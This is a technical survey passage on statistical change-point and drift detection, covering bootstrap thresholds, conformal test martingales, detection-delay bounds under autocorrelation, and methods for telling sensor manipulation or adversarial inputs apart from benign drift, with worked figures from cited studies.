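*Nonparametric sequential change-point detection for multivariate time series* (Kojadinovic and Verdier, 2020) describes a detector that allows for serial dependence and limits the probability of a false alarm over a fixed period. Monitoring starts after m reference records and ends at record n. At each new record, one version of the detector computes the KS distance between the records before and after each possible change time since monitoring began, weights these distances, and takes the largest. Two other versions use squared differences between the distribution functions.

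These statistics tend to grow as monitoring goes on, so a constant threshold would concentrate the false alarms near the end. Kojadinovic and Verdier divide the period into p intervals with a separate threshold for each. They simulate the whole path of the detector many times and record its maximum in every interval. The first threshold is the (1 − α)^(1/p) quantile of the maxima from the first interval. They drop the paths that exceed it, compute the second threshold from the rest, and repeat this for each later interval. With α = 5% and four intervals, each interval has a false alarm probability of about 1.3%.

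The simulated paths come from a variant of the wild bootstrap that applies the random weights to the empirical distribution function. The method has only the m reference records to imitate a run of n, so it shrinks the time scale. If monitoring lasts as long as the reference period, half of the reference records represent the reference data and half represent the new records. If it lasts three times as long, a quarter represent the reference data and the other three quarters represent the new records.

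Kojadinovic and Verdier prove that the false alarm probability approaches α as the reference record grows, provided the series is stationary and its dependence on the past dies out fast enough. They simulated AR(1) series with coefficients φ up to 0.5 and reference records of 50 to 400 observations, and the method raised too many false alarms when the records were short. The excess was clearest at φ = 0.3 and 0.5, and it shrank with longer records. Using more intervals increased the excess, probably because errors in the early thresholds carry over to the later ones. A sensor with φ = 0.9 is well outside the range they tested.

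They also applied the method to daily returns of the NASDAQ share index, with the 251 returns of 2019 as reference data. The method raised an alarm on 12 March 2020 and dated the change to 21 February, near the start of the fall in prices caused by the Covid-19 pandemic. The threshold for independent data gave an alarm on the same day, so this example provides little evidence of how well the bootstrap corrects for strong dependence.

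### Bootstrapping whole monitoring runs

An operator can get similar protection for any detector by applying the block or stationary bootstrap to an entire monitoring run.

1. Fix the schedule: the number of reference records, the window length, the interval between tests and the number of tests in a run.
2. Draw one continuous series from the reference record, long enough for the reference data and the whole run. Choose the block length as for a single test and copy whole records.
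3. Use the first part as the pseudo-reference and pass the rest through the detector in order, with the same overlap between windows as in service. Store the statistic from every test.
4. Repeat this B times.
5. To limit the probability of a false alarm over the period, find the largest statistic in each run and set the threshold at the 1 − α quantile of these maxima.
6. To reach a target average run length instead, try a threshold and count the tests in each run up to its first alarm, or up to the end if there is none. Divide the total by the number of runs with an alarm, and adjust the threshold until the result equals the target.

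The last step assumes the false alarm rate is roughly constant over time, which is reasonable for windows of fixed length. If the statistic grows during monitoring, the operator needs separate thresholds for different parts of the run, like those Kojadinovic and Verdier use.

The simulated runs reproduce the dependence between readings within blocks, the overlap between windows, and the errors that all tests share because they use the same reference data. Steps 5 and 6 also reduce the number of draws needed. To keep the chance of a false alarm in a month of hourly tests at 5%, the operator takes the 950th smallest of 999 maxima. A separate threshold for each test would require a tail probability near 1/14,000. However, each run requires computing 720 statistics, or about 720,000 in all.

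Keeping the real reference data in every run and resampling only the stream would make the threshold too low, because the stream would consist of records that are also in the reference data, and the two would look too similar. Cobb and colleagues avoid this bias by never letting a record appear in both the reference data and the stream. Drawing a new pseudo-reference for each run also largely avoids it when the reference series is long, although the resulting rate is an average over possible reference series.

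A short reference record still tends to make the threshold too low. A month of readings at one a minute contains 43,200 values, so simulating a month from a record of 10,000 uses each value more than four times on average, and the simulated months vary less than real ones. The operator should therefore check the run length on held-out data, although a few months of clean data are not enough to confirm a target of one false alarm a year.

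### Conformal test martingales

Conformal test martingales need no simulated threshold. They convert each new record into a p-value, for example the share of records so far that are at least as unusual as the new one, with ties broken at random. If the records are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The method bets against this, starting with a capital of 1 and multiplying it at each record by f(p), where f is a function that averages to 1 between 0 and 1. With f(p) = 1/(2√p), a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, and a p-value of 0.5 reduces it to 71% of its previous value.

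As long as nothing changes, the capital is a martingale with expected value 1. The probability that a non-negative martingale starting at 1 ever reaches 1/α is at most α. If the alarm is raised only when the capital reaches 20, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, even if monitoring never ends.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that detection can be very slow under this guarantee. With the function above, the logarithm of the capital falls by 0.19 per record on average when nothing changes. After 1,000 such records the capital is typically around e^(−193), and it has to recover from that loss before it can trigger an alarm. The delay can therefore grow in proportion to the time before the change. Older versions designed for a target average run length can also be slow, with delays that grow with the square root of the target.

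The remedy is to start a new bet at every record and add up the capital of all bets, each with a fixed weight. If the weights sum to at most 1, raising an alarm when the total reaches 1/α keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below α. If every weight is 1, raising an alarm when the total reaches γ guarantees an average run length of at least γ. This is because each record adds one unit of capital, and the existing bets neither gain nor lose on average. The expected total therefore grows by 1 per record, and the total takes at least γ records on average to reach γ. The same rule limits the probability of a false alarm within the first m records to m/γ, which rules out a detector that often raises a false alarm in its first hour.

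With suitable bets, which the method learns from the data, the delay is approximately log γ divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how strong the evidence from each new record is against the old distribution. For a normal variable whose mean rises by 1.2 standard deviations, the divergence is 0.72, so a target run length of 10,000 implies a delay of about 13 records. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that no method can do better to first order in the limit where the change comes late. A late change matters because each p-value compares a record with all earlier ones. If the change comes early, records from the new distribution soon dominate the comparison and the evidence of a change weakens.

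These guarantees do not hold for a raw sensor series, because serially dependent records are not exchangeable (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026, *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*). A warm spell, for example, can produce ten p-values near 0.05 in a row, which multiply the capital by about 3,125 under the function above. A bet that starts at the beginning of the spell would then push the total past a limit of 720, even though the underlying distribution has not changed.

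### One data point per episode

When a system repeats the same task, the operator can treat each repetition as a single record. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of aircraft taxiing along a runway. Camera images within one run depend heavily on each other, but this is not a problem if the runs are exchangeable.

For each new episode, the method picks a random episode from held-back older data, and a neural network predicts which of the two is more recent. Without a shift, the network is right half the time, however it was trained. Each correct prediction multiplies a running score by 1.46, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.54. Raising an alarm when the score reaches 100 keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below 1%. After each episode, the network trains on the new data, so it can learn to recognise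 shifts absent from its earlier training data.

The multipliers determine which shifts the method can find. The logarithm of the capital grows on average by the network's accuracy minus 0.62 per episode. At 80% accuracy, the capital takes about 26 episodes to reach 100. At 60% accuracy, the logarithm falls on average, so the method will probably never raise an alarm even though the shift is real. In experiments with a flight simulator and a robot, Luo and colleagues detected gradual shifts up to eleven times faster than a baseline method. They state that the method suits only repeated tasks and is mainly useful for gradual changes.

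An operator of a continuously running sensor could treat each day as an episode. But at 80% accuracy, detection would take almost a month, and days are not exchangeable if hot weather lasts for a week.

### Many features at once

Testing several features separately raises the chance of a false alarm. With 14 independent features, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51% every time the detector runs. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of features. It is valid whether or not the features are independent, but it pushes each threshold further into the tail. For one false alarm a month with hourly tests of 14 features, each test needs a rate of 1/10,080. As Hennhöfer and colleagues note, a conformal p-value based on n calibration records cannot be smaller than 1/(n + 1), so this rate requires at least 10,079 records.

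The correction is also too strict when features move together. An operator can instead resample the maximum:

1. Divide each feature's statistic by its bootstrap standard deviation, so that all features are on one scale.
2. In every resample of whole records, find the largest of these values.
3. Set a common threshold at the 1 − α quantile of the maxima.

Suppose the 14 statistics are normal and every pair has a correlation of 0.9. For an overall false alarm rate of 5%, Bonferroni sets the threshold at 2.91 standard deviations, which gives an actual rate of about 1.4%. The resampled maximum sets it at about 2.43. If one feature's statistic shifts by three standard deviations, it crosses the lower threshold 72% of the time and the higher one 53% of the time. When the features are independent, the two thresholds are almost identical. The operator can combine the resampled maximum with bootstrapped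 monitoring runs by taking the maximum over all features and all tests in a run.

If an operator is testing hundreds of sensors and several have probably changed, they may care more about the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Hennhöfer and colleagues include in their software, sorts the m p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kα/m, and raises an alarm for the k sensors with the smallest p-values. This permits more false alarms when there are also many real ones. If nothing has changed, every alarm is false, so the false discovery rate equals the probability of at least one false alarm.

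### Five detectors over thirty simulated days

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured false alarms under repeated testing on the Adult Income dataset, which has 14 features for about 30,000 people. On each of 30 simulated days, every detector compared a new batch with a fixed reference dataset. Singh ran the experiment five times, with batches of 50 to 500 records. The detectors used KS, MMD, a related distance called the least-squares density difference, a classifier trained to tell new records from old ones, and the population stability index (PSI).

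PSI is popular in credit scoring. It divides a feature into bins and adds up

(q − r) × ln(q/r)

over the bins, where r is the bin's share of the reference data and q its share of the new batch. Singh used ten bins and the customary alarm limit of 0.2. With no drift, PSI raised alarms on the following number of days out of 30.

| Batch size | Days with a PSI alarm |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 29 |
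| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |

The main problem is that the limit does not depend on the batch size. When nothing has changed and the reference dataset is large, PSI averages about 9/n for ten bins and a batch of n records. For n = 50 that is 0.18, just below the limit. When many features are monitored, at least one is almost certain to exceed it. A bootstrap threshold computed for the actual batch size would avoid this.

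Singh's tables cannot show the benefits or drawbacks of the Bonferroni correction. Singh writes that it substantially reduced false alarms, but the tabulated counts for KS, MMD and the density difference are the same with and without it at every batch size. Singh also gives the corrected level as about 0.007, whereas 0.05/14 is 0.0036. Even without the correction, MMD raised only 9 alarms in 1,500 days over the ten batch sizes and five repetitions, whereas a permutation test at the 5% level should raise about 75.

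Singh drew every batch at random from the dataset, so the records had no serial dependence and the PSI alarms came only from small batches and a fixed limit. Batches of 200 consecutive sensor readings could produce far more alarms, because at φ = 0.9 their effective sample size is only about 11.

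## What an alarm can show about its cause

A shift test only checks whether the test window follows the same distribution as the reference data. An alarm is evidence that it doesn't, but doesn't show why. A stricter threshold doesn't help identify the cause, because the false alarm rate only describes how often the test raises an alarm when nothing has changed.

Suppose a temperature sensor starts to read two degrees too high. Its electronics may have aged, or an intruder may be adding two degrees to every reading. If both causes produce the same readings, any statistic computed from them, including a neural network's output, has the same value in both cases. A longer record doesn't help distinguish the causes unless their readings start to differ.

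### The total variation bound

More often, manipulation and benign drift produce streams whose distributions differ somewhat but overlap. Let M be the distribution of the stream under manipulation and D its distribution under benign drift. A classifier that assigns causes to alarms labels an alarm as manipulation when the stream falls in some set A. Its detection rate is M(A), the probability of that label under manipulation, and its false attribution rate is D(A), the probability of that label under benign drift.

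The total variation distance between M and D is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set:

TV(M, D) = max over A of |M(A) − D(A)|.

It follows that, for every classifier,

detection rate − false attribution rate ≤ TV(M, D).

If M and D are identical, the distance between them is zero and the classifier labels streams as manipulation equally often under both. A classifier reaches the bound if it labels a stream as manipulation exactly when the stream is more probable under M than under D.

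Suppose benign drift shifts the mean of a temperature sensor by one degree on average and manipulation shifts it by two, with both shifts normally distributed with a standard deviation of one degree. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.38, so an operator who accepts a false attribution rate of 5% can detect at most 43% of manipulations from the size of the shift. The best rule at that rate is to attribute shifts above 2.6 degrees to manipulation, which detects only 26% of manipulations.

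The operator seldom knows M or D. He may have records of past drifts, but the next drift may be of a new kind, and he probably has few or no confirmed manipulations. If several drift distributions are plausible, the one closest to M limits what he can guarantee. Reducing the stream to a summary such as its MMD value cannot add information and may lose some. Other evidence, such as a record of who logged in to the sensor, can increase the distance between M and D because the operator then compares more than the readings.

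### When manipulation is rare

If manipulation is rare, even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the alarms it labels as manipulation. Suppose 2% of alarms come from manipulation, the rest come from drift, and a classifier labels 90% of each kind correctly. That accuracy requires a total variation distance of at least 0.8 between the two kinds. Out of 1,000 alarms, 20 come from manipulation, and the classifier labels 18 of them correctly. The other 980 come from drift, and it labels 98 of them as manipulation. Only 18 of the 116 alarms it labels as manipulation, or about 16%, are labeled correctly.

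The same calculation is easier to extend in odds. Before the verdict, the odds of manipulation are 1 to 49. A "manipulation" verdict multiplies them by the detection rate divided by the false attribution rate, here 0.9/0.1 = 9, which gives 9 to 49. For the verdict to be right half the time, this ratio would have to be 49, so a classifier that detects 90% of manipulations would need a false attribution rate of 1.8%. To reach that ratio in the temperature example, the operator would have to blame manipulation only for shifts of a little over five degrees or more, and would catch fewer than one manipulation in a thousand.

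If a second check had the same accuracy and made its errors independently of the first, it would raise the odds to 81 to 49, or a probability of 62%. Two detectors on the same sensor are unlikely to err independently, because an unusual heatwave can mislead both.

The classifier is still useful for deciding which alarms to investigate first. If the operator investigates only the 116 alarms it labels as manipulation, instead of all 1,000, he finds 18 of the 20 manipulations. How far he should trust a single verdict depends on the share of alarms caused by manipulation, which is assumed here to be 2%. If the share were 20%, 69% of the "manipulation" verdicts would be correct. The operator's records may understate the share, because they list unrecognised manipulation as drift.

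### How long a small manipulation can go unnoticed

An operator can only ask about the cause once there is an alarm, and serial dependence can delay the alarm considerably. In 1971 Gary Lorden derived a limit on how quickly any detector can respond. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of his work, gives it in this form for long average run lengths γ:

expected delay ≈ log γ / I for the best possible detector.

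The logarithm is natural, and the delay is the worst case over the time of change and the readings before it. I is the information per observation, the average amount by which one new observation raises the log-likelihood of "changed" relative to "unchanged". For independent observations it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section. If the mean of a normal variable rises by half a standard deviation, I = 0.5²/2 = 0.125. With an average run length of 10,000 observations, log γ is 9.21, so the delay is about 74 observations.

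Lai extended the bound to dependent data in 1998. *Modeling and Quickest Detection of a Rapidly Approaching Object* (2023) explains that his version uses the probability of each reading given the readings before it. For an AR(1) sensor, this amounts to looking at the residuals. After a lasting rise of δσ, the residuals increase by only δ(1 − φ)σ, while their variance is σ²(1 − φ²), which gives

I = (δ²/2) × (1 − φ)²/(1 − φ²) = (δ²/2) × (1 − φ)/(1 + φ).

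Dependence therefore divides the information by the same variance factor that raised the false alarm rate in the first section. When φ = 0.9, the factor is 19, so the delay in detecting a rise of half a standard deviation increases from 74 readings to about 1,400. At one reading a minute, the delay increases from 74 minutes to about 23 hours. The table gives the approximate delay in readings for an average run length of 10,000.

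| Rise in the mean | φ = 0 | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25σ | 295 | 884 | 5,600 |
| 0.5σ | 74 | 221 | 1,400 |
| 1σ | 18 | 55 | 350 |
| 2σ | 5 | 14 | 87 |

Someone who tampers with a strongly autocorrelated sensor can go unnoticed for a long time by keeping the change small, since halving the shift quadruples the detection delay. Making false alarms rarer adds relatively little delay. If the operator raises the average run length between false alarms from a week to a year, the delay for a half-σ shift at φ = 0.9 increases from 1,400 readings to about 2,000.

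Real detectors are slower than the best possible detector, which knows the distribution of the data before and after the change. CUSUM, the standard optimal test, adds up log-likelihood ratios and raises an alarm when their sum, counted from the starting point that makes it largest, is large enough. *Consensus-based Distributed Quickest Detection of Attacks with Unknown Parameters* (2018) notes that CUSUM requires the parameters of the attack, which an operator normally doesn't have.

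### How much harm a hidden attack can do

*Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) studies how much damage an attacker can do while remaining hard to detect. In its model, a controller steers a physical process by sending signals over a network, and the attacker can replace these signals. The controller uses a Kalman filter to estimate the state of the process from noisy measurements and to predict each measurement. The difference between the actual measurement and the prediction is called the innovation. Without an attack, the innovations are independent and normally distributed.

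Bai and colleagues call an attack strictly stealthy if no detector raises an alarm more often with the attack than without it. They prove that this happens exactly when the measurements have the same distribution in both cases, that is, when the total variation distance is zero. They also prove that such an attack cannot make the controller's estimates less accurate. Bai and Gupta had argued earlier that an attacker who doesn't care about detection can degrade performance arbitrarily, and that the need to stay hidden limits the damage.

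An attacker who accepts some risk of detection can do some harm. Let ε be the information that each measurement provides about the attack, in the same units as I above. For a system with one measured output, the mean squared error of the predicted output can rise by at most u times the normal variance of the innovations, where

u − log(1 + u) = 2ε.

For small ε, u is about 2√ε. If ε = 0.01, the error can rise by up to 21% of the innovation variance, and by Lorden's formula, detection takes about 920 measurements with an average run length of 10,000. If ε = 0.0025, the limit is 10% and detection takes about 3,700 measurements. An attacker who does half as much harm can therefore stay hidden about four times as long.

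Bai and colleagues also show that an attack can be detected when single innovations depart from their normal distribution or when successive innovations become dependent on each other. An operator who tests the residuals of a fitted model should therefore check them for autocorrelation as well as for a change in their distribution.

These results compare an attack with the normal operation of a linear system that the controller models exactly. If a valve wears out, the model becomes slightly wrong, and the innovations can become autocorrelated without an attack. The bounds limit how well an attacker can hide in ordinary noise, but they do not give the operator a way to distinguish an attack from wear.

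The proof that strictly stealthy attacks are harmless also depends on the attacker controlling only the signals sent to the process. An intruder who controls the sensors can replay a normal day's readings while the process does something else. Kulinski and colleagues assume that the adversary controls only some of the sensors, because an attack that controlled all of them could not be detected from sensor data alone.

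### Assuming that manipulation is larger than drift

To attribute an alarm to manipulation or drift, the operator has to assume that the two differ in some observable way. One option is to tolerate changes no larger than drift usually produces and treat larger ones as suspicious.

Tolerating some drift makes detection slower. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) replaces the single reference distribution with a class of acceptable ones and proves a bound like Lorden's for independent data. The information depends on how far the changed distribution lies from that class. If the operator tolerates rises of up to 0.3σ and somebody raises the mean by 0.5σ, the nearest tolerated distribution is 0.2σ away. The information therefore drops from 0.125 to 0.02, and the delay grows from 74 to about 460 independent observations. At φ = 0.9, the delay is about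 8,750 readings, or six days at one reading a minute. If the manipulation stays below 0.3σ, no detector can find it from the mean without also raising alarms for tolerated drift.

The assumption has worked well in at least one experiment with images. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) looks for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier go wrong. It compares a batch of incoming images with clean reference images, using their features, the values that the classifier computes just before its final decision. Earlier tests of this kind mostly applied MMD to the features, and they needed large batches. One of them, SAMMD, detected a standard attack 83% of the time with 50 altered images but only 29% with ten.

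Zhou and colleagues replace MMD on the features with two other measures. Variance discrepancy compares how spread out the features are:

V = average k(x, x) − average k(x, x′)

Here x and x′ are different images from the same sample, and the statistic is the squared difference between V for the reference images and V for the batch. The other measure, perturbation-based covariance discrepancy, adds random noise to each image many times and records how the image's features vary. It then uses MMD to compare these patterns between the two samples. USAD combines both measures and detected the same attack in every trial with ten images.

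Zhou and colleagues tested how the measures respond to benign drift. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, as the reference and CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of similar photographs, as the benign shift. For the attack, they used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the classifier's error, and let it change each colour value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. Each batch contained 50 images.

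| Measure | CIFAR-10.1 batches flagged at the nominal 5% threshold | Attacks detected at that threshold | Attacks detected when 1% of CIFAR-10.1 batches are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance discrepancy | 9.75% | 100% | 99.93% |
| Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy | 7.77% | 100% | 99.57% |

The total variation bound implies that the distributions of batches under this attack and this benign shift barely overlap. But the benign shift was small. It raised the share of flagged batches from the nominal 5% to at most 10%, so a slightly higher threshold was enough to tolerate it. A new camera or a foggy week could change the spread of the features much more. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their tests detect any difference in the measured quantities, whether or not an attack caused it. If only 2% of shifted batches were attacks, about a third of the flags at the 1% setting would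 still be wrong.

They also assume independent images and set the threshold by permutation, which is a particular problem for variance discrepancy. Consecutive video frames resemble each other, so the spread within a short batch is smaller than in the reference data even when nothing has changed. Similarly, for sensor readings with φ = 0.9, the variance within a window of 50 readings is on average 29% below the true variance. Shuffling the pooled data removes this effect from the resampled windows, so dependence alone can trigger an alarm for a change in spread. Block resampling preserves most of the effect.

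Attackers who know how the detector works can make their attacks harder to detect. When Zhou and colleagues had the attack minimise the detector's own statistic as well as fool the classifier, variance discrepancy alone detected 19% of batches of ten, down from 100% when the attack only had to fool the classifier. The combined test detected 82% of batches of ten and nearly all batches of 20. Against a different adaptive attack, which also tried to keep the changes to the images small, the combined test detected only 45% of batches of 50. These tests compared attacks with clean CIFAR-10 images and did not measure how well USAD separates an adaptive attack from benign drift. The section on log streams also discusses attackers who adapt to a classifier.

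An attacker can also mix a few altered images with many clean ones. When 10% of the images were adversarial, USAD detected 65% of batches of 50 and 96% of batches of 1,000. At 1%, it detected about 7% of the larger batches, barely more than its false alarm rate. When the adversarial share halves, detection requires roughly four times as much data, and the reference sample has to grow along with the batch.

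Benign drift can also be large. Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Raw-Curve Quantum Fingerprints*, identify quantum processors by their measurement results, so that a cloud customer can check which machine ran a job. They measure how far a new set of results lies from a processor's usual ones, scaling each direction by its normal variation. Over about three weeks, natural drift raised the average distance for one processor from 5.84 in the earlier samples to 13.28 in the later ones. There were only 25 samples in all, and a single extreme one accounts for much of the increase; the median of the later samples was 8.32. Part of the rise may also be due to fitting, because the earlier samples defined the usual results. An operator who treated every large distance as an attack would probably still have mistaken the extreme sample for one. Ma and colleagues use one confidence score both to warn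 of drift and to detect attacks, so a low score does not identify the cause.

### Assuming that manipulation breaks relations

Drift often moves related quantities together. A hot day raises the readings of all the thermometers in a building, but an intruder who controls one thermometer changes only its reading. The operator can therefore look at the relation between the readings instead of their size.

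Bayram and Cordy (2026), in *Feature-Context Consistency*, apply this idea to networks of accounts, such as cryptocurrency wallets linked by payments. They compare each account's features with its context, the average of its neighbours' features. Honest accounts tend to resemble the accounts they deal with. The method reverses the sign of any feature that is typically opposite between neighbours. A fraudster can choose a new account's features and links but cannot change existing accounts.

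The detector is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a neural network with one layer of hidden units, trained only on accounts presumed honest. It assigns each account a free energy, which is low for accounts similar to the training data. The Context Boost score is how much the free energy falls when the network also receives the account's context. A low score means the account's neighbours do not help explain it, so the detector flags the account.

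Bayram and Cordy prove that honest accounts have a higher expected score than fraudulent ones under five assumptions:

1. The features of honest accounts are positively related to their context on average.
2. For honest accounts, a certain share of the hidden units respond positively to both the features and the context often enough.
3. The features and contexts have bounded mean squares.
4. A fraudster's context can activate the hidden units only to a limited extent, set by a number ρ₁.
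5. For honest accounts, the gains from the units in assumption 2 exceed all negative contributions by at least γ per hidden unit. (This γ is a margin, not a run length.)

The separation also requires ρ₁ũM ≤ γ − ε for some positive ε, where ũ is the average size of the context weights and M bounds the size of the contexts. The expected scores then differ by at least ε times the number of hidden units. A fraudster who obtains a more convincing context increases ρ₁, which shrinks this guaranteed gap.

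Individual scores vary, so errors can be common even when the two averages differ. For a threshold halfway between the averages, Bayram and Cordy bound each error rate by four times the variance of the scores divided by the square of the gap. If the gap is four standard deviations, each error rate is at most 25%. At two standard deviations the bound reaches 100% and is vacuous, which they acknowledge can happen.

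Bayram and Cordy also prove a limit on how far the scores can move under smooth drift. In their experiments on Ethereum phishing and banned Reddit users, the false alarm rate stayed close to the 5% target over 20 steps of drift, compared with 89 to 100% for a standard network without the context. For four kinds of attack, a randomly chosen fraudulent account looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one at least 96% of the time. The four did not include an attack with access to the detector's internal calculations, which they treat separately as a stress test.

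The assumption fails if a criminal buys or hijacks an old account, because the account keeps its real neighbours and history, so its context can remain convincing. It also fails for an honest newcomer who has dealt with few others, or only with unusual ones, and so lacks an established context for the same reason a new fraudulent account does.

Benign drift can also break relations between sensors. If one of two neighbouring thermometers ages, their readings diverge just as they would if somebody had tampered with it. The next section describes an experiment with attacks hidden among natural shifts in sensor data.

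### Assuming that manipulation is sudden

An operator may suspect tampering when a change happens from one reading to the next, because wear and seasons act slowly. Autocorrelation makes large jumps easy to recognise. At φ = 0.9, a sudden rise in the mean raises the first residual ten times as much as each later one. Information grows with the square of the increase in the residual, so the first reading provides as much information as 100 later ones.

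A sudden start therefore shortens the delays in the table for φ = 0.9 by about 100 readings. A sudden rise of 0.5σ still takes about 1,300 readings to detect. A rise of 2σ takes about 87 readings to detect if it comes in gradually, but a sudden one often triggers an alarm at the first reading.

Small jumps are hard to recognise as sudden. The residuals have a standard deviation of 0.44σ, so a jump of 0.5σ is only 1.15 residual standard deviations. Even without a change, about a quarter of residuals are at least that large in either direction.

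Many benign changes are also sudden, such as when a technician replaces a sensor or a software update changes the units. A gap in the record can look like a jump too. If a sensor that reports once a minute sends no data for an hour, its next reading is almost independent of the last one, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of 1.4σ.

Suppose 90% of manipulations start suddenly, and so do 30% of the benign changes that cause alarms. If 2% of all alarms come from manipulation, a sudden start raises the probability of manipulation to only about 6%. A gradual start lowers it to 0.3%. A manipulator who knows that the operator looks for jumps can therefore avoid suspicion by introducing the change slowly.

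## Telling manipulation from drift in sensor streams

An intruder who controls one sensor can imitate its usual readings, but he can't easily imitate its relation to sensors outside his control. Kulinski and colleagues base a detector on this difference. They assume the intruder can observe and overwrite some sensors in a network but can't see the others. His best way to avoid detection is then to draw readings from the compromised sensors' usual distribution, independently of the rest of the network.

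Kulinski and colleagues simulate this attack by shuffling one sensor's values within the test window. Shuffling doesn't change the sensor's histogram, so a KS test of that sensor alone cannot detect the attack. They assume that no sensor's value causes another's and that a compromised sensor stays compromised.

### Testing each sensor against the others

Let p be the distribution of the reference data, q that of the test window, and x₋ⱼ the simultaneous readings of all sensors except sensor j. The test for sensor j asks whether

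q(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ) = p(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ) for every x₋ⱼ.

The statistic is the average distance between these two conditional distributions. We can estimate it by taking a set of readings x₋ⱼ, finding the most similar records in each sample, and comparing their values of xⱼ. This is slow, and with many sensors even the most similar records may not be very similar.

The alternative is to fit a density model to each sample and compare the models' scores. Here the score is the gradient of the log-density with respect to the record, ψ(x) = ∇ log p(x), whereas Wu and Apley's score was a gradient with respect to the model's parameters. Since

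log p(x) = log p(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ) + log p(x₋ⱼ)

and the last term doesn't involve xⱼ, the j-th component of the score depends only on the conditional distribution of sensor j. A single gradient therefore supplies the statistics for all sensors at once. The statistic for sensor j is the average squared difference between the j-th components under the two fitted models.

Suppose two normally distributed sensors have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The first component of the score is −(x₁ − ρx₂)/(1 − ρ²). Shuffling x₁ removes the correlation, and the component becomes −x₁. Unless ρ is zero, this changes the component even though each sensor's own distribution stays the same. The second component changes by the same amount on average, so with only two sensors the test can't identify which one the intruder controls. Adding a third related sensor makes this possible, because the compromised sensor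 loses its relation to both of the others, while they remain related to each other.

### Results for 25 simulated sensors

Kulinski and colleagues simulated networks of 25 sensors with four patterns of dependence. Half of the trials contained an attack on one sensor. The detector raised an alarm if any sensor's statistic exceeded its threshold at a significance level of 0.05/25, then flagged the sensor with the largest statistic as the one attacked. An attack counted as found only if the detector flagged the right sensor. Recall is the share of attacks found, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct.

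The difficulty depends on the mutual information between the attacked sensor and the other 24, which is zero if the attacked sensor is independent of the others. The second column of the table converts this to the share of the attacked sensor's variance that the others explain. The conversion assumes natural logarithms and uses the normal variables behind the simulation.

| Mutual information | Variance explained | Score test: precision | Score test: recall | KS tests of single sensors: recall |
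|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 33% | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 18% | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 10% | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 2% | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

The score test therefore works with fairly weak relations between sensors, but not with very weak ones. At a mutual information of 0.01, the nearest-neighbour version found 36% of attacks, more than the score test, but over half of its alarms were false. It also took 2.2 seconds per test, compared with 0.04 for the score test.

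When the intruder controlled three sensors, the operator had to specify the number of compromised sensors for the method to find. At a mutual information of 0.2, in three of the four network types, between 71% and 74% of the sensors the method flagged were compromised. In the fourth, 44% were. Random guesses would be right 12% of the time.

### Real data in time order

The simulated records were independent over time. Kulinski and colleagues then used three real datasets: household energy use, gas sensors in a home, and COVID-19 deaths in the ten hardest-hit US states (with New York City counted separately). They took differences between successive readings to weaken the serial dependence, compared adjacent windows, and attacked one series in half of the trials.

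With the ordinary bootstrap, which resamples single records, the detector raised an alarm in every trial, so its alarms could not be used to tell whether there was an attack. Its recall was 100% and its precision 50%. The replacement, Time-Boot, draws random unbroken stretches of clean, held-out data and splits each into a pseudo-reference and a pseudo-window. Unlike the samples from the block methods described earlier, these stretches have no joins, and any natural change between neighbouring windows contributes to the threshold.

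Recall fell to 8.9% on the energy data, 2.3% on the gas data and zero on the COVID-19 data. The table also gives the share of clean trials with an alarm. The paper doesn't list these rates, but they can be calculated from the precision and recall because half of the trials were clean.

| Data | Threshold and density model | Time order: attacks detected | Time order: clean trials flagged | Shuffled: attacks detected | Shuffled: clean trials flagged |
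|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Ordinary bootstrap, normal | 100% | 100% | 98% | 33% |
| Energy | Time-Boot, normal | 8.9% | 44% | 96% | 32% |
| Energy | Time-Boot, deep | 62.6% | 51% | 94% | 27% |
| Gas | Ordinary bootstrap, normal | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3% |
| Gas | Time-Boot, normal | 2.3% | 18% | 100% | 32% |
| Gas | Time-Boot, deep | 4.5% | 16% | 100% | 2% |
| COVID-19 | Ordinary bootstrap, normal | 100% | 100% | 89% | 44% |
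| COVID-19 | Time-Boot, normal | 0% | unknown | 83% | 28% |
| COVID-19 | Time-Boot, deep | 0% | unknown | 66% | 21% |

Kulinski and colleagues attribute the low recall to the higher threshold, which allows for natural shifts and so lets attacks go undetected among them. But on the energy data, the threshold was also too low for clean windows. The detector flagged 44% of them at a nominal 5% level, five times the rate at which it flagged attacked windows. This is probably because the half of the data held out to set the threshold differed from the half they tested.

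The deep density model reshapes the data in layers until they look normally distributed, which lets it represent more complicated distributions. It raised recall on the energy data to 62.6%, although the other figures in the same table fit a recall of 69.6% better, which would put the false alarm rate at 57%. But it flagged clean windows almost as often as attacked ones, so an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by only about 1.2. It identified the right sensor in 3% of its alarms.

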